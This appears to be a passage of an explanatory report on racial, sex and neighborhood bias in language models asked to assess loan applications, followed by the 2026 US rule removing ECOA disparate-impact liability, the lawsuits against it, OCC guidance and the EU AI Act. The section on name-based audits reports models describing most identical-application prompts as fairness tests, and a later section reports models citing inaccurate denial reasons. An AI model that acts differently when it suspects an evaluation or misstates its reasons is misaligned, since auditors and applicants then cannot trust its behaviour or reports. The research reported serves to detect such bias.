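| Black minus white | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 | 14 of 18 | 13 |
| Degree minus no degree | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 | 16 of 18 | 10 |

Older applicants scored 0.41 points lower on average than younger ones. Some models differed from the averages. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated Black applicants lower than white ones.

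The title refers to white men without degrees, the lowest-rated of eight groups. They averaged 75.87, 2.94 points below Black women with degrees. About half of that gap comes from the degree, which is not a protected trait under ECOA. The rest is a difference by race and sex between applicants with identical finances, and a lender that acted on that difference would be committing disparate treatment against white men.

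Black applicants received an average rating of about 77.8, and white applicants about 76.8. Whether this difference would change a loan decision depends on the lender's cutoff. A lender with a cutoff of 75 would approve the average applicant from either group, while one with a cutoff of 77 would approve only the average Black applicant. Because every applicant had the same finances, the ratings can't show whether the effect is larger for applicants with weaker finances, as it was with GPT-4 Turbo, or how large a change in credit score would have the same effect.

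Developers may have overcorrected between 2024 and 2026, but the two experiments also used different loans, questions and wording, which could also explain the different results. Chupilkin does not settle on a cause but mentions training on human feedback as one possibility.

### When only the name changes

Both experiments stated the applicant's race. A US lender rarely has that information for a consumer loan, and a model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used names instead. They paired each of 12 invented consumer credit files with 40 names and sent every version to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

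The models approved 56% of the applications, with no significant difference between groups. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher than those with white names. This difference was in the same direction as Chupilkin's result but was too small to remain significant after a correction for the study's 36 comparisons.

How the models were asked affected their answers about as much as the applicants' names did. When models ranked four applicants of varying quality, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any difference between groups. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal and described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. They described requests this way just as often when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood,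 so the repetition, rather than the names, may have prompted these descriptions.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that such a test can easily mislead. When they reworded the instructions for a set of job applications, models appeared to rate applications with Black names 0.32 points lower. The schedule had happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, and the effect disappeared when they compared the same applications. They did not reword the instructions for loan applications.

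Names are also a weak signal of race. They suggest social class as well, and a model that gives equal ratings may have failed to connect a name with a race. It may also have made the connection without using it, and the output alone doesn't show which happened.

### Traces of race inside Gemma

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined both a language model's output and its internal calculations. The researchers, who work at the Bank of England, used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Google model that anyone can download. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one.

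Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white name and 10 in favor of the Black one. A small bias might change few decisions, so the researchers also measured how strongly the model preferred "approve" to "deny". That preference did not differ significantly between white and Black names either.

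Gemma processes text in 48 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each pair $i$, Tripathy and Buckmann took the hidden states after layer $l$ at the end of the prompt, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,\text{Black}} - h^l_{i,\text{white}}\right)$$

Gemma's hidden states distinguished between names associated with different racial groups. The length of $\mu^l$, which would have shrunk toward zero if this information had been lost, grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer before falling to about 8 in the last. Two sets of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference. Even at its peak, however, $\mu^l$ was only about 1% of the size of the hidden states.

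To see whether this trace could affect a decision, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model was working, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha\,\mu^l$$

The experiment started with 32 approved applications under white names. Steering with $\alpha = 40$ in the middle layers turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction on denied applications with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model that also approved both groups equally, steering had its strongest effect on applications with Black names. Steering produced no reliable changes in Meta's Llama 3.1.

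The test shows that the trace can change decisions when it is enlarged, but the enlarged version was very large. If $\mu^l$ is 1% of the hidden state, 40 times $\mu^l$ is 40% of it, far more than any name adds by itself. The comparison with same-race names is also weaker than it looks, because those differences were shorter and the same multiplier would have changed the hidden state less.

The trace of race inside the model makes no difference to an applicant whose file is processed exactly as in the tests. A loan officer also knows the race of an applicant she meets, and the law requires only that she not act on it. The phrase "biased internals" in the title therefore goes further than the evidence about ordinary use. The trace matters more to a lender that plans to change the model or its instructions, because equal approvals under one prompt do not guarantee equal approvals under another.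 Tripathy and Buckmann found that either changing the instructions or retraining the model slightly could produce a large racial gap.

### The same model with a different clue

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 treated Black and white names alike in the Bank of England researchers' test, but it did much worse in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), which changed the neighborhood instead of the name. The study used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. It gave each application to four small models twice, once with the original area's figures and once with those of a mostly white area in the same city with a similar income level.

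Llama's denial rate was on average 12.0 percentage points higher for the version from the minority area. For Hispanic areas in New York, it denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the others. The average gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral.

These figures probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompt gave the area's minority percentage as a number, and a lender may not hold the neighbors' race against an applicant. The prompt also left out credit scores, which the applications with names included, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on. All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

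Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap in this test. An instruction to ignore the neighborhood cut Llama's gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but slightly raised Qwen's. Asking Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. Fairness instructions therefore don't work on every model as "use no bias" did on GPT-4 Turbo, and a lender would have to test its own prompt.

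The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from HMDA's standard list. Mistral, which denied both versions of the applications almost equally often, gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of its denials in New York's Hispanic areas and for 7.7% when the same applicants appeared to live in white areas. The finance model cited credit history more often in some minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. Such reasons don't tell an applicant what to fix, and neither do the wrong reasons allegedly given at Earnest.

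### What lenders use them for

Lenders in 2026 seem to use language models mostly for support work. Tripathy and Buckmann write that using the models alone to assess credit is not standard practice, and that they usually predict risk less well than established methods on tabular data. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54% of firms had at least piloted AI for credit risk modeling, but that figure covers every kind of AI. The most common uses were internal tasks such as process automation.

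First Internet Bank uses AI agents to review small-business loan applications for compliance. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that this cut the work from eight to ten hours to under one. Mortgage lenders use language models to extract figures from documents, as a software vendor describes in National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*.

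PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. An undated survey in McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* found that most institutions were trying generative AI in areas that included credit decisions. None of these accounts describes a lender that lets a language model approve or refuse consumer applications by itself.

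Since August 6, 2026, Fannie Mae has required lenders that sell it mortgages to have formal policies and oversight for AI, including AI used by vendors, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). In the UK, a forum of regulators and firms planned to report in 2026 on credit assessment as a high-stakes use of AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

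Support work can still affect who gets a loan. If a model misreads an applicant's pay records, every later decision will be based on the wrong income. A memo drafted by the model can also influence the underwriter who reads it. Jung's study suggests that officers may follow the same advice more readily for men, so even advice that treats men and women alike can lead to unequal decisions.

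## The 2026 change in US credit discrimination rules

US credit models normally don't use race or sex, so even a model that has learned from biased decisions might not treat anyone differently because of a protected trait. Until July 2026, applicants and regulators could challenge such a model under ECOA because of its effects. The CFPB has now decided that ECOA does not allow such challenges, and two lawsuits seek to overturn that decision.

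### How a lender could lose under the old rule

The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the ECOA regulations, added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977. Under the commentary that the CFPB has now deleted, a neutral lending practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal even if the lender did not mean to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a "legitimate business need" that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

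The order of proof came from employment law and had three steps. Take the bank in the two-district town, whose group-blind model refused 92% of group B and 28% of group A when the cutoff was 80%:

1. The applicants show that a practice harms their group more. Here they would point to the two denial rates and trace the difference to the model's use of the district.
2. The bank must show that the practice meets a business need, such as predicting repayment. It would struggle, because the model learned from officers' decisions. The bank's own files also show that all 620 borrowers in District 1 repaid, as did all 780 in District 2.
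3. If the bank gets past the second step, the applicants can still win by showing that a less harmful method would work as well. A model without the district would approve all 1,600 creditworthy applicants and refuse 20% of each group.

The test did not require equal approval rates. A lender that denied one group more often because of differences in credit scores could defend the gap by showing that the scores predicted repayment and that no method that did less harm worked as well.

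Real disputes would be harder to decide than the one in the town. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B, and 60 of the 1,200 borrowers default. Without one of its inputs, the model approves 690 applicants in group A and 580 in group B, and 68 of the 1,270 borrowers default. If the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default, removing the input reduces its profit from $60,000 to $59,000. A court would have to decide whether the model without that input meets the lender's needs "as well" as the original.

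### What changed on July 21

The CFPB published its rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B, along with a comment that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be open to challenge. Using a neutral input now violates ECOA only if the input is an intentional proxy for a protected trait.

In the two-district town, the officers who refused creditworthy B applicants broke the law, and they still would today. A modeler who trained on their decisions without knowing about the bias probably did not break it. The bank's position is less clear if it discovers whom its model excludes and keeps using it. A court might infer intent if a lender kept a useless input after learning its effect, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lenders' groups asked the Bureau to state that statistical gaps alone cannot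 prove disparate treatment, but the Bureau declined and left the question to the courts.

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Many commenters said intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Bureau answered that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. It added that if ECOA does not cover unintended effects, that "is a choice of Congress."

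### The argument over ECOA's wording

ECOA makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected trait. In its 2015 Fair Housing Act decision, the Supreme Court looked for wording that covers an action's results as well as its motive. The Bureau lists phrases that have passed this test, and ECOA contains nothing similar. Employment law covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

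In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the first of the lawsuits, the National Fair Housing Alliance counters that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. This argument is weak because, as the Bureau notes, the Court also used "because of" in the same decision without apparent distinction, and either phrase can just as easily describe deliberate discrimination.

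Critics have a stronger argument based on another part of the Fair Housing Act, its section on home lending. That section makes it illegal "to discriminate against any person" because of race and other traits. It has no wording about effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The section resembles ECOA in wording and subject.

The Bureau replies that the lending section is next to an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits. It argues that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. By contrast, ECOA's own exemptions, such as permission to use age in a scoring system, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The exemptions do differ in this way, but the Bureau concedes that Congress added the one for appraisers well after it passed the lending section.

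ECOA also requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional" when they set punitive damages. Commenters took this to mean that some violations are unintentional, but the Bureau thinks the provision may refer only to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

### What Congress and the courts had said

The legislative history supports the critics. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau acknowledges this evidence but gives more weight to the statute's text. Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976, as the Bureau recounts, which considerably weakens the objection from some of the rule's supporters that the report came two years after Congress wrote the original ban.

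The Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. This is weaker evidence because bills fail for many reasons.

The Bureau counted two federal appeals courts that had found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more had assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Bureau objects that none of them analyzed the statute's wording closely.

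The Bureau also relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must find a statute's best meaning themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The ruling helps the Bureau abandon the Federal Reserve's old reading, but it also means judges need not accept the Bureau's new one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

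### Whether the old test pushed lenders to use race

The Bureau worries that a lender trying to avoid disparate-impact claims will measure its results by race and then treat people differently to even out those results. It says this could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The Alliance answers that the Bureau gives no example of such balancing from the test's five decades of use. It says lenders instead changed policies such as how they count untaxed income. Suppose a lender treats $3,000 a month in disability benefits like $3,000 in wages, although the benefits recipient keeps more of the money. Correcting this helps everyone with untaxed income, and the lender doesn't need to know any applicant's race.

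The Bureau's concern applies mainly to repairs like the fairness penalty in Tenev's experiment, which raised scores wherever minority applicants were common. Dropping an input that does not predict repayment is different, because the lender has a reason to drop it that is unrelated to race. The old test allowed lenders to look for changes like this.

The Alliance also argues that removing an unjustified barrier helps some borrowers without disadvantaging others, because the number of loans is not fixed. That is true if the lender makes more loans, but not if it denies as many people as before, as the repaired models in Tenev's test did.

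An industry commenter told the Bureau that lenders already have every incentive to drop policies that stop them from making good loans. The simulations with Home Credit's data suggested that this incentive can be small.

### Two lawsuits and no ruling

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the whole rule. Besides the arguments about ECOA's meaning, they say the Bureau ignored evidence and allowed only 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving. They also say the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

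BLDS analyzes lending data for banks, and SolasAI sells software that finds and reduces bias in credit models. Both say they have lost work as lenders reorganize in response to the rule. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but if they are right, some lenders are already testing their models less.

The second suit was filed on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. Both suits also challenge the rule's other two parts, on discouraging applicants and on special lending programs.

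Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day. Neither case seems to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. The Bureau designed the three parts to stand separately, so a court could strike down one and leave the others in force.

### Where effects still count

ECOA still forbids disparate treatment, including using a neutral policy as a pretext. Lenders therefore still can't use group-aware models, even where such models would predict repayment more accurately, as they did in the audit of the fintech lender.

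The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, because the Supreme Court has interpreted that act to allow such claims and a CFPB rule about ECOA cannot change that. Unlike ECOA, however, the act does not prohibit discrimination based on age, marital status or income from public assistance. If the Bureau is right that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, an older applicant harmed by a lender's neutral mortgage policy would have no disparate-impact claim based on age under either law.

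Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many such cases, because an executive order from April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." That leaves most of these cases to private plaintiffs and the states. Massachusetts, for example, used its consumer protection law as well as ECOA against Earnest.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block New Jersey's own new disparate-impact rule. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the state is pushing lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. This is the same concern the Bureau raised, here applied to a state rule.

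State laws could limit the effect of the federal change. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would barely change their compliance programs, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. The consultancies' lost business suggests that some lenders disagree.

The legal protection now depends heavily on the type of loan, and so does the evidence:

| Type of loan | Does the lender record race and sex? | Does federal law cover disparate impact? |
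|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes, under HMDA | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Small-business loan | From 2028, at the largest lenders | Generally no, on the CFPB's reading |
| Credit card, car loan or student loan | Generally no | No, on the CFPB's reading |

### What future records will leave out

In 2010, Congress ordered the collection of small-business lending data, but lenders do not have to comply until 2028. The CFPB says in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that its narrower version will be simpler for lenders and improve data quality. Fewer required fields may well mean fewer errors. But the data will leave out denial reasons and smaller lenders' loans, so a researcher who found a gap would have less information to explain it and no way to compare large lenders with small ones.

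Lenders still cannot ask about race and sex for most consumer loans, so those that want to check their models usually have to guess these traits, as the fintech platform did. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this practice could continue. The Bureau did not forbid it but declined to add guidance to the regulation, saying it would be too detailed. The Alliance cites comments from banking and business groups as a sign that lenders fear the Bureau will treat their efforts to reduce disparate impact as disparate treatment.

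The exception that lets lenders ask about race or sex for self-tests has also become harder to interpret. If ECOA does not cover unintended effects, a test of those effects may no longer qualify.

The rule could also change who appears in loan records. Lenders still cannot discourage people from applying because of a protected trait, but the ban now covers only words and images, not decisions about where to open branches or advertise. A lender that advertised only in white neighborhoods could have equal denial rates for white and minority applicants because few minority borrowers had applied.

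Discouragement can also happen in person. In a 2024 study by the CFPB and the Justice Department, Black and white testers posed as well-qualified small-business owners during 100 visits to 23 institutions. Staff encouraged the Black testers less than the white testers and more often steered them toward products they had not asked about. The CFPB called the study a pilot and warned against generalizing from it. Application files do not record such treatment, so a model trained on them cannot learn it directly, but the model also has no data on people who gave up on applying.

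Finally, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. Lenders designed these programs for people they would probably have refused or offered worse terms under their usual standards. The loans could therefore show how some people who would usually be refused repay, which lenders normally can't observe because of the selective labels problem. Programs based on other criteria, such as little credit history, can still produce some of this evidence.

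### Bank examiners and "super intelligence"

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank regulator where Tenev works, issued guidance for its examiners on banks' use of AI. The guidance, *Super Intelligence* (2026), follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI, so it can cover ordinary credit models.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Under the framework, examiners should look harder at systems whose failure would do more damage. Banks may classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much it decides on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple scorecard that refuses loans automatically could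 therefore rank as riskier than a language model that summarizes documents.

The framework supplements existing rules and sets no new expectations for banks. Better Markets, an advocacy group, says the framework fails to address fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons for a denial, but accurate reasons alone would not reveal inherited bias. For example, the bank in the two-district town could truthfully tell every refused applicant that the model had marked them down for their district.

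### Europe's duty to check the data

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

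A European bank in the two-district bank's position would therefore have to examine its officers' past decisions before training a model on them. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot find or correct bias without it.

The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how to separate bias from real differences in risk, so European lenders will face the same statistical problems as American ones. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.
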